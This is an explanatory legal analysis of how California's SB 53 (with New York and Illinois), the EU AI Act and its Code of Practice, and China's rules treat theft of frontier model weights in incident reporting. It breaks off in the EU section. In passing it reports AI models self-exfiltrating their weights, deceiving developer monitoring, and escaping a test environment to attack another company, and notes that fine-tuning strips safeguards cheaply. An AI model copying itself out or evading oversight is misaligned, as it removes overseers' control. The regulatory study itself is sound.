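# Theft of frontier AI model weights under EU, California and Chinese incident reporting rules

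## What model weights are and why their theft is hard to classify

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A present-day language model is a network of small processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to its mistakes until the output is useful. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in September 2025, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Anyone who has the complete set of weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

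Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private, and customers send requests to copies on servers the company controls. If someone steals the weights of such a closed model, the company permanently loses that control. Since 2025, California, the European Union and China have each adopted rules that require companies to report serious incidents to an authority. The three sets of rules treat weight theft quite differently, partly because of what a thief actually gets.

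### A file that anyone can run

The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US policy research organization RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on one portable drive and would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The size helps the defender somewhat, since such a large transfer is easier to notice or block than a small one.

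Weights are also a more self-contained target than an AI company's other knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but someone who breaches those servers can steal a finished product and sometimes infer part of the know-how from it.

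A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides computing power, RAND names only one other thing a thief needs, the model's architecture (the design of the network before training), which the thief might infer from the weights.

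The developer also cannot take the file back. A thief makes a copy and leaves the original in place, so deleting or locking the original does not affect the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the same problem with models whose developers release the weights on purpose. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep using and sharing it. A company can fix a flaw in a closed model for every customer at once, but the fix does not reach a copy on someone else's machine. Researchers have tried building distinctive patterns into weights so that they can recognize a copy later, but they have not yet found patterns that reliably survive changes to the model.

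Filters that screen requests and answers, usage logs, and staff who can close an abusive account are part of the developer's service, so they stay behind when the weights are stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) locates many other safeguards, such as limits on the content a model will produce, in the weights themselves. The thief gets these safeguards too, but can remove them quickly, usually by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes, and a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues that needed ten examples and less than $0.20. Attempts to make safeguards harder to remove have had mixed results. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), "unlearning", which aims to delete dangerous knowledge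 from a model, tends to hide the knowledge instead, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the best current methods.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses this evidence to argue against restrictions on open release. Customers can do the same thing through a paid fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights secret protects less than it seems to. That is true, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples and cut a customer off, while nobody can cut off a thief. A better reason for caution is that a stripped model is only as dangerous as its abilities allow. OpenAI reported that hostile fine-tuning did not bring the open-weight models it released in 2025 up to its thresholds for high capability. Closed models are more capable on average, though, which is why thieves would want them.

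### What counts as theft

Exfiltration is the technical term for the unauthorized copying of data, here model weights, out of the systems meant to hold it. The everyday phrase "stolen weights" is looser and can refer to at least five different events.

- An outsider breaks in and copies the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the likely candidates anywhere from amateur hackers to nation-states.
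- An employee or contractor copies it. This person may have had every right to open the file, and the offense lies in where the copy went.
- The company, or a partner it trusted with the weights, lets them out by accident. Nobody broke in, yet the copies are just as permanent.
- The model copies its own weights out, without a person directing it. This is self-exfiltration.
- An intruder reaches the systems that hold the weights, and the company cannot establish whether a copy left.

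RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These statements can both be true if a leak does not count as theft, so the number of past cases depends on the definition used.

An intrusion with no proof of copying is hard to classify for a different reason, because the company may never learn what the intruder did. SB 53 addresses this by listing unauthorized access to weights, modification of weights and exfiltration together, although all three count only when death or bodily injury results. Under that wording, it makes no difference whether the intruder copied the weights, only accessed them, or altered them in place. A rule that named only exfiltration would leave the company to decide how much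 evidence of copying it needs before it has anything to report.

Self-exfiltration is hard to classify because theft ordinarily has a human culprit, and here there is none. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* lists unauthorized disclosure of information, cyber threat and even theft as possible categories. The EU's code for AI developers instead treats self-exfiltration as an insider threat, as Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. This puts the model in the same class as a disloyal employee.

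A model can also break out of a test environment and do damage while its weights stay where they are. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, called this an escape, and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, described systems that broke out of a testing environment and hacked another company. An escape in this sense is something a model does, whether or not its weights move, and a duty to report escapes need not cover the movement of weights, or vice versa.

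Distillation is not on the list, although politicians and journalists often call it theft. Distilling a model means training another, usually weaker one on its outputs. A rival can do this by sending the model many questions through the ordinary customer interface and collecting the answers, without the weights ever leaving the company. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of doing this through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have since issued a joint advisory about such campaigns, which Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* summarizes.

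Some descriptions of distillation make it sound like weight theft. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, gives "model extraction" as another name for it, and Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities breaking into US networks, which would be a different act. A distilled model also differs from a stolen copy. According to the same newspaper's account of Kratsios's memo, distillation does not reproduce the original's full capabilities, though it lets the imitator leave out the safety protections. A company whose model a rival has distilled has had customers abuse their accounts, perhaps on a huge scale, but it has not lost a file, so a duty triggered by the exfiltration of weights does not apply.

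### The parts of a reporting duty

Governments make companies report incidents because precautions fail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, argues that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so officials need what it calls adverse event reporting to learn about the harms that occur in practice.

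Any incident reporting duty has four parts: whom it binds, what event triggers it, when the clock starts, and who receives the report. British data protection law, for example, requires organizations that handle personal data to report a breach of that data to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, according to CSIS's *Select List of Global Cyber Incidents Reporting Requirements*.

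Weight theft fits poorly into incident reporting rules. The developer is the natural party to require reports from, since it holds the weights and is the most likely to know that someone has copied them. Lawmakers then have to decide which developers to cover, and Bommasani and colleagues note that they usually do so with an imperfect threshold such as the computing power used in training. But the thief, or someone who got the copy from the thief, does the later harm, and neither will file a report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such people would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push legitimate companies to deploy their models safely.

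The hardest part is deciding what triggers the duty to report. The developer's loss is complete once the copy has left, but harm to anyone else may come months later in another country, or never. A duty to report harms fits a simpler case, in which a company offers a product, the product hurts someone, and the company finds out. Bommasani and colleagues write about monitoring the impacts of AI after deployment, but the developer never deployed the stolen copy and may not yet have released the model to anyone.

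That choice determines when the reporting deadline starts to run. If it runs from discovery of the theft, the company's security staff can say when it began. If it runs from discovery of a harm, the company first has to hear of the harm and then connect it with the stolen copy. Misuse of a stolen copy, unlike misuse by a customer, leaves no traces in the developer's records, and after some fine-tuning the copy may no longer carry any identifying mark. A company could therefore miss a deadline without knowing that it had started.

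It can be unclear who should receive a report of stolen weights, because the theft is at once a crime, a cybersecurity breach, a loss of trade secrets and a possible danger to the public, and most governments have a different office for each. The harm may also occur in another jurisdiction, where the authorities may never have heard of the theft even if it was reported where the servers are located.

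### Harm-based and breach-based duties

Most of these difficulties come back to how lawmakers write the trigger. A harm-based duty arises only after a listed harm has happened. A breach-based duty arises from the theft or intrusion itself, whether or not harm has followed. The British 72-hour rule is breach-based, since a company that loses customer records does not wait for a fraudster to use them. The EU AI Act's general definition of a "serious incident" is harm-based. In the text that Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, it covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

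- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A copied file fits that list only if the developer's own commercial loss counts as serious harm to property.

A duty to report only after harm occurs has a practical advantage, because injuries are easier to recognize than intrusions and, one hopes, rarer, so the receiving office is not overwhelmed with notices. The drawback for stolen weights is that the report is due too late for a warning to prevent the first injury.

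The three regimes classify weight theft differently. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers (companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report an exfiltration of weights to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) once it has resulted in death or bodily injury. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show compliance with the AI Act, lists exfiltration and self-exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories report such breaches to the European Commission's AI Office under a separate deadline. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has enforced the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures since 1 November 2025. *China slaps 1-hour deadline on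 reporting serious cyber incidents*, a post by the blogger Dissent (2025), reports that the measures apply to "network operators", in effect anyone who owns, manages or provides network services. They would grade a theft of weights like any other incident, by the data lost and the damage done.

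## The Californian position: a theft is reportable once it has caused death or injury

SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. It requires the largest AI companies to publish how they manage severe risks, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, called it "very light touch" at a September 2025 hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Its short incident-reporting section applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. Developers must tell Cal OES about any "critical safety incident" involving one of their frontier models, so they have to report a stolen model under the act only if the theft meets the definition of that term.

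### What counts as a critical safety incident

The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm that follows when a "catastrophic risk", as the act defines it, comes to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model, if someone dies or is hurt because of it
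- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

One person's broken wrist would meet the injury requirement in the clause on weights, since the act sets no minimum number of victims, does not require the injury to be serious, and does not limit where it happens. The theft can also cause the injury indirectly. Copying a file hurts nobody directly, so "results in" has to include harm that someone later does with the copy, or the clause would cover almost nothing.

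Damage other than death or injury does not make a theft reportable under this clause. If a gang used a stolen model to empty bank accounts or hold a company to ransom, the developer would have nothing to report under it unless somebody was also killed or injured.

The requirement of death or injury probably applies to unauthorized access as well as to exfiltration. If it applied to exfiltration alone, a company would have to report an intruder who only looked at the weights, but not one who took them without causing death or injury, which a legislature is unlikely to have intended.

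### Could a harmless theft fit another clause?

The clause on catastrophic risk looks like the best candidate, because it covers property damage as well as death and injury. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Careless storage of weights could fit the first part of that definition.

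The clause applies only if the model itself does one of three things the act lists: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The model does none of these when a person copies the file, so the clause can apply only later, when someone runs the copy and a disaster follows.

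Self-exfiltration comes closer to being reportable, because a model that copies itself out is evading its developer's control. "Property" in the act includes intangible property, so a company might argue that losing a model worth over $1 billion is itself the harm. That argument is strained, because the developer still has its weights and the act excludes any loss in the value of equity, which is probably the form most of the damage would take. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that "harm" in this clause might mean something other than the listed thresholds. Even on the broadest reading, some harm must already have happened.

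The act's "loss of control" clause requires death or bodily injury, so it does not make a theft reportable if nobody has been hurt. The theft could otherwise fit the clause, because the act does not define "loss of control" and a developer whose weights are on a stranger's server has lost control of the model in the ordinary sense.

The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that requires no harm. If a model deceived its developer's monitoring in order to copy its own weights out, the developer would probably have to report it straight away, as long as the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model used an unguarded route without deceiving anyone, the developer probably would not have to report it. The clause never applies to a human thief, even one who deceives the developer.

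So before anyone is hurt, California clearly requires a company to report an exfiltration only if the company's own model deceived it. A theft by an outsider or employee, or an accidental leak, becomes reportable only once it has caused death or injury.

### The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines

A developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report as it learns more. Members of the public can also send reports, but Cal OES does not have to review them.

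For a theft, the 15 days start when the company discovers the whole incident, including the injury. Suppose a company finds in January that someone has copied its weights, and in June the copy helps someone injure a stranger. The 15 days start only once the company knows of both the injury and its connection with the theft, which is June at the earliest.

The act has a faster rule for emergencies. When a developer finds that a critical safety incident carries an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. This rule seems at first to cover a dangerous theft, since a company that learns a terrorist group has its weights would surely see an imminent risk of death.

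As worded, the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft becomes one only after it has resulted in death or injury. The rule therefore covers a theft that has already hurt somebody and threatens to hurt more people, but not one that is about to cause its first death or injury.

There is some evidence that lawmakers expected the rule to cover more. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the September hearing, gives the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. This could happen before anyone was harmed, so the example does not obviously meet the definition it was meant to illustrate. The act also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and one of its findings refers to informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks".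 A court could rely on both, but it would still have to give the words about death and injury some meaning, and it is hard to see what meaning would include a theft that had caused neither.

### How the injury condition got into the law

California lawmakers considered three different tests in about a year for when a theft of model weights must be reported. The earliest was in SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 bill (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). It covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights if the incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks and crimes, or something comparably grave. The developer had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning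 of the incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill's incident reporting requirements unreasonable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 for other reasons. In the parts of his message that the Assembly committee quotes, he objected that the bill targeted the most expensive models regardless of how people use them. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

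When Wiener turned SB 53 into a frontier safety bill in July 2025, its test for reporting incidents involving weights was broader than SB 1047's. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists any unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident, without requiring any risk or harm. That version required the developer to report the incident to the Attorney General within 15 days. The bill's sponsors, a group of advocacy organizations, defended the list of incidents as "tightly defined".

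The 24-hour rule also dates from July, when the committee asked whether 15 days was too slow in an emergency and whether the Attorney General was the right person to respond. The rule worked well with the July definition, because every theft was an incident and one that put lives at risk had to be reported to the police within a day. The September amendments changed what counted as an incident but left the emergency rule almost unchanged, so it lost most of its use for stolen weights without anyone having to argue for that.

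Industry groups had criticized the July definition. A coalition led by CalChamber told the Assembly committee that the bill should drop its "vague triggers". It also said that developers could not report incidents in systems run by other companies, because they did not control those systems. The Business Software Alliance objected to the weights clause in particular. Its letter of 21 August gave the example of an employee who gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. Under the July text the company would have to report this, and the alliance predicted "over-notification" that would not improve safety.

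Two weeks later, on 5 September, Wiener amended the bill. The Assembly committee's list of changes made to answer opposition concerns included limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The amendments also removed property damage from the loss-of-control clause and added the words about catastrophic risk to the deception clause. They dropped a fifth kind of incident, a model first crossing one of its developer's own danger thresholds, and required reports to go to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General.

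It is unclear who proposed the injury wording. Wiener said at the hearing that he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the same hearing that the amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders over concerns about large developers. Encode also told CalMatters (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*) that the governor's office helped shape the final version. The Business Software Alliance's letter comes closest to documenting a reason, but the alliance did not ask for an injury condition. Its complaint was about trivial access, and the amendment also excluded serious thefts.

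### The case for waiting until someone is hurt

The clerical-error example raises a real concern. Large companies change file permissions all the time, and some of those changes will be mistakes. If developers reported every mistake involving weights, the act would require Cal OES to review each report, and notice of a real theft could wait unread among notices about misconfigured permissions. Requiring death or injury excludes nearly all of those notices.

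SB 1047's test would have removed most of it too, because a clerk's accidental access does not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties. The injury condition is preferable because it is clearer. Whether somebody has died or been injured is a question of fact, whereas SB 1047 would have required a company in the middle of an investigation to judge how much more likely a disaster had become, often without knowing who had the weights or what they wanted. Two companies with the same facts could have reached opposite answers, and a prosecutor could later have second-guessed either one.

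This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the company must also connect the injury to the stolen copy. The CalChamber coalition's objection about systems a developer does not control also applies to a thief's computer, yet the injury condition makes the reporting duty depend on what happens on that computer.

The burden on companies was another consideration. The Business Software Alliance argued that short reporting deadlines pull staff away from fixing the problem. This argument is especially strong for a break-in, because the people who would write the report are probably also trying to find out what the intruder took. The politics also favored a light reporting requirement. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and Wiener was trying to write one he would sign. Anthropic supported the amended SB 53 and wrote that the bill would formalize practices it and many of its competitors already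 followed. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted a national policy instead, according to CalMatters.

Finally, Cal OES, which would receive the report, is an emergency management office. It can help when people are injured, but when a foreign intelligence service has copied a file, it can do little except pass the information to others, including the federal government, as the act permits. The Assembly committee itself wrote that the police could respond to an imminent threat more swiftly and effectively than Cal OES might.

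Holding the information also has risks. CalChamber and two other trade associations warned that Cal OES would have to protect even summaries of companies' internal risk assessments from criminals and foreign adversaries. Recent accounts of how someone broke into an AI company's servers would be more useful to the next intruder than those summaries. The act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the danger would come from hackers.

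These arguments are strong against the July text but weaker against an intermediate rule, such as a duty to report only confirmed copying. Critics have objected to the death-or-injury condition on that ground, and there were proposals in 2026 to change it.

### What else the act requires about weights

SB 53 does more to prevent theft than to require that it be reported. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting *unreleased* weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change,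 with a justification, within 30 days.

The July draft required these descriptions "in specific detail". The CalChamber coalition compared that to a bank putting a plan of its security cameras online, and the enacted version requires companies to describe only how they approach each subject. Companies can also redact what they need to in order to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, provided they keep the unredacted text for five years. A published framework may therefore show that a company guards its weights but not how well.

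Every three months by default, large developers also send Cal OES confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. A summary might mention a model's attempt to evade oversight, since the framework has to address that risk. Theft by an outsider is not internal use, so a company has no obvious reason to include it.

The whistleblower provisions give the state another way to learn of a theft. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, so a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. The broader definition affects who is protected but does not add to what the company must report.

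A protected employee can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the transparency part of the act. Not reporting a harmless theft does not violate that part, but a large developer's failure to follow its own framework does. If a theft succeeded because the company skipped its published security practices, an employee could report that, and the Attorney General would learn of the theft even if nobody had been injured. This depends on someone being willing to come forward, and the September amendments removed protection for contractors, who may be the ones to notice the problem.

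The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report an incident. The July amendments had allowed up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that put lives at risk. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under this act if they don't.

The trigger appears unchanged since 2025. In May 2026 the codified reporting section in Counsel Stack, a legal database, had the same deadlines and recipient as the act Newsom signed, and the two states that legislated during 2026 adopted the definition's wording. From 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover "critical safety incident", so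 any change to that definition would have to start with the legislature.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a test close to SB 1047's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 made the theft, accidental release or escape of weights reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it substantially. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has California's weights clause, including the condition that death or bodily injury results. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the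 amendments also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires independent audits, which neither of the other states does, but the weights clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* is again the same as California's. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as a set that looks intentionally coordinated. Companies benefit because they can use one definition in all three states.

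| Text | What happens to the weights | Further condition | Ordinary deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Theft, misuse, accidental release, unauthorized access or escape | Demonstrably higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | None | 15 days |
| SB 53 as enacted | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury | 15 days |
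| New York, as passed in 2025 | Theft, misuse, accidental release, unauthorized access or escape | Demonstrable evidence of higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours |
| Illinois, 2026 | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours |

New York and Illinois both set shorter deadlines than California. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois also starts its 72 hours at reasonable belief, and developers report to the state's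 emergency management agency and its Attorney General (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). If the risk is imminent, the Illinois deadline is 24 hours (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

Starting the deadline at reasonable belief answers one of the Business Software Alliance's complaints about SB 53, that "discovering" an incident could mean suspecting, believing or confirming that it happened. A theft alone still does not start the deadline, because the belief must be that a critical safety incident has occurred. In both states, as in California, stolen weights do not count as one until the theft has caused death or injury. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

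## The European position: the theft is itself a serious cybersecurity breach

The American state laws make a theft of weights reportable only after someone has died or been hurt. The European Union's binding law, the AI Act, also defines reportable incidents by the harm they lead to. But companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice alongside it promise to report an exfiltration of weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Whether a company should report a theft that has hurt nobody to a European regulator depends on how the Act and the code interact, and on whether it signed the code.

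### What the AI Act requires

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model qualifies if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that the duties would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

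Two duties in Article 55(1), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, are relevant to stolen weights. A provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Neither duty mentions theft, and the reporting duty doesn't specify a number of days.

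Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of the harms listed earlier. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticized the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague. Copying a file from a storage server does not make an AI system malfunction, and it is debatable whether the break-in is an incident "of" an AI system.

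Recital 115 in the Act's preamble, which explains these duties, refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A thief's later use of the stolen copy to attack a hospital fits that phrase reasonably well, but the copying alone does not.

Under the Act alone, a theft that has hurt nobody is probably not a serious incident. The AI Office could argue that the theft is serious harm to property, because the developer has lost exclusive control of something very expensive to make. That argument is weak, because the developer still has its weights and the list seems meant to cover damage that AI does to other people and their belongings.

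### The Code's five-day deadline

Signatories of the Code make a more specific promise in Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter. They agree to send an initial report by a deadline that depends on what their model's involvement led to.

| What happened | Initial report due within | Also a harm in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
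| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

A company has half as long to report a stolen model as to report a death. The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the chapter specifies business days elsewhere. They apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the chapter does not define.

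The chapter's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorized actor. An intruder's access to the weights therefore counts as exfiltration even if the company cannot prove that a copy left. An accidental leak probably counts once an outsider has the file. It is unclear whether an employee who is allowed to open the weights but takes them home without permission is an "unauthorised actor", though elsewhere the chapter treats disloyal staff as a threat to guard against.

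A company also cannot easily argue that an exfiltration was too minor to be a "serious" breach. The glossary says that "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers, so exfiltration always counts as a serious breach. Even the Business Software Alliance's example, in which an employee gains access to weights through a clerical error and changes nothing, is arguably reportable within five days. A company could answer that the chapter also asks signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of managing systemic risk, and that such an error poses no systemic risk.

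Another difficulty is that the deadline applies when "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach. This wording fits a model that copies itself out or attacks another company. When a human steals the model, however, the model is what was taken, not what led to the breach. A company that did not want to report could rely on this, but the glossary's reference to unauthorized actors makes it fairly clear that the drafters meant to include human thieves.

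### What starts the clock and what the company reports

The five days start when the company becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". The company must report once it reasonably suspects that its model was involved, so the five days presumably start at that point too. Otherwise, a company that only suspected a theft would have to report it but would have no deadline. After a theft, the company would reach that point during its own security investigation, whereas in California it must also learn that a stranger has been injured.

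The initial report has to give the following, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
- the resulting harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material exists on the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

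A company that does not yet have some of the required information can say so in the report, which makes the five-day deadline easier to meet during an investigation. The item on harm was clearly written for other kinds of incidents, and would be blank for a theft that had hurt nobody.

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolution, adding an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns it found in monitoring. The company can call the incident resolved without recovering the file. Under the glossary, it should repair the harm "if possible" and assess and mitigate the systemic risks, which might mean warning people the stolen model could be used against. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

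### Does the theft have to have hurt someone?

The Code and the Act appear to conflict. Providers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the duty to report serious incidents, but the theft of model weights is not obviously a serious incident under the Act's definition.

On the harm-based reading, the Act's definition of "serious incident" applies, because under the glossary the Act's definition "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation of a term that Article 3 defines. "Serious incident" is such a term, and the whole commitment is about serious incidents. The table of deadlines would then set how quickly a company must report an incident that has already caused one of the Act's harms. The five-day line would have little effect, though a theft that led to a death would still have to be reported in five days instead of ten.

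A theft without harm would be closer to what the chapter calls a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but "ultimately did not". The word "ultimately" fits theft badly, because nobody can know that a stolen model will never do harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post for a company that trains businesses in AI compliance, points out that near misses appear in the Code but not in the Act. A near miss can still oblige a signatory to update its Model Report, the document that justifies releasing a model, and to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. So even on the harm-based reading, the AI Office should learn of a serious theft if the company has already released the model. However, the Code sets no deadline for the update beyond a "reasonable amount of time".

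On the breach-based reading, the theft is reportable as soon as the company is aware of it. The sentence that sets the deadlines ties them to a list of events, including exfiltration, and does not use the term "serious incident" for those triggers. The other three lines of the table repeat harms from Article 3(49) almost word for word, so the drafters would hardly have needed to add cybersecurity breaches if a breach counted only when it caused one of those harms. They also asked signatories to read the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to manage risks rather than record injuries.

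The Commission has published one report on how to interpret the Code, but it covers Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk, rather than Commitment 9. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8's ordinary wording, its place among related provisions and its purpose. It also considers *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read EU rules so that they have a practical effect. For Commitment 9, the ordinary wording of the deadlines, their purpose and *effet utile* favor the breach-based reading, while the relationship to the Act and the glossary favor the harm-based one.

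The breach-based reading better fits what signatories to the Code promised, so a signatory should report even a harmless theft within five days. Because the harm-based reading better fits what the Act requires, the Commission might struggle to show that a signatory that failed to report such a theft broke the law.

### What the Commission has said

The best-known official guidance is the European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on serious incidents under Article 73 of the Act, published in September 2025. They use the same definition, but Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and the draft expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models in Article 55(1)(c). The law firm Freshfields also notes this limit. The guidelines may influence how people understand the definition, but they do not set the rule for stolen weights.

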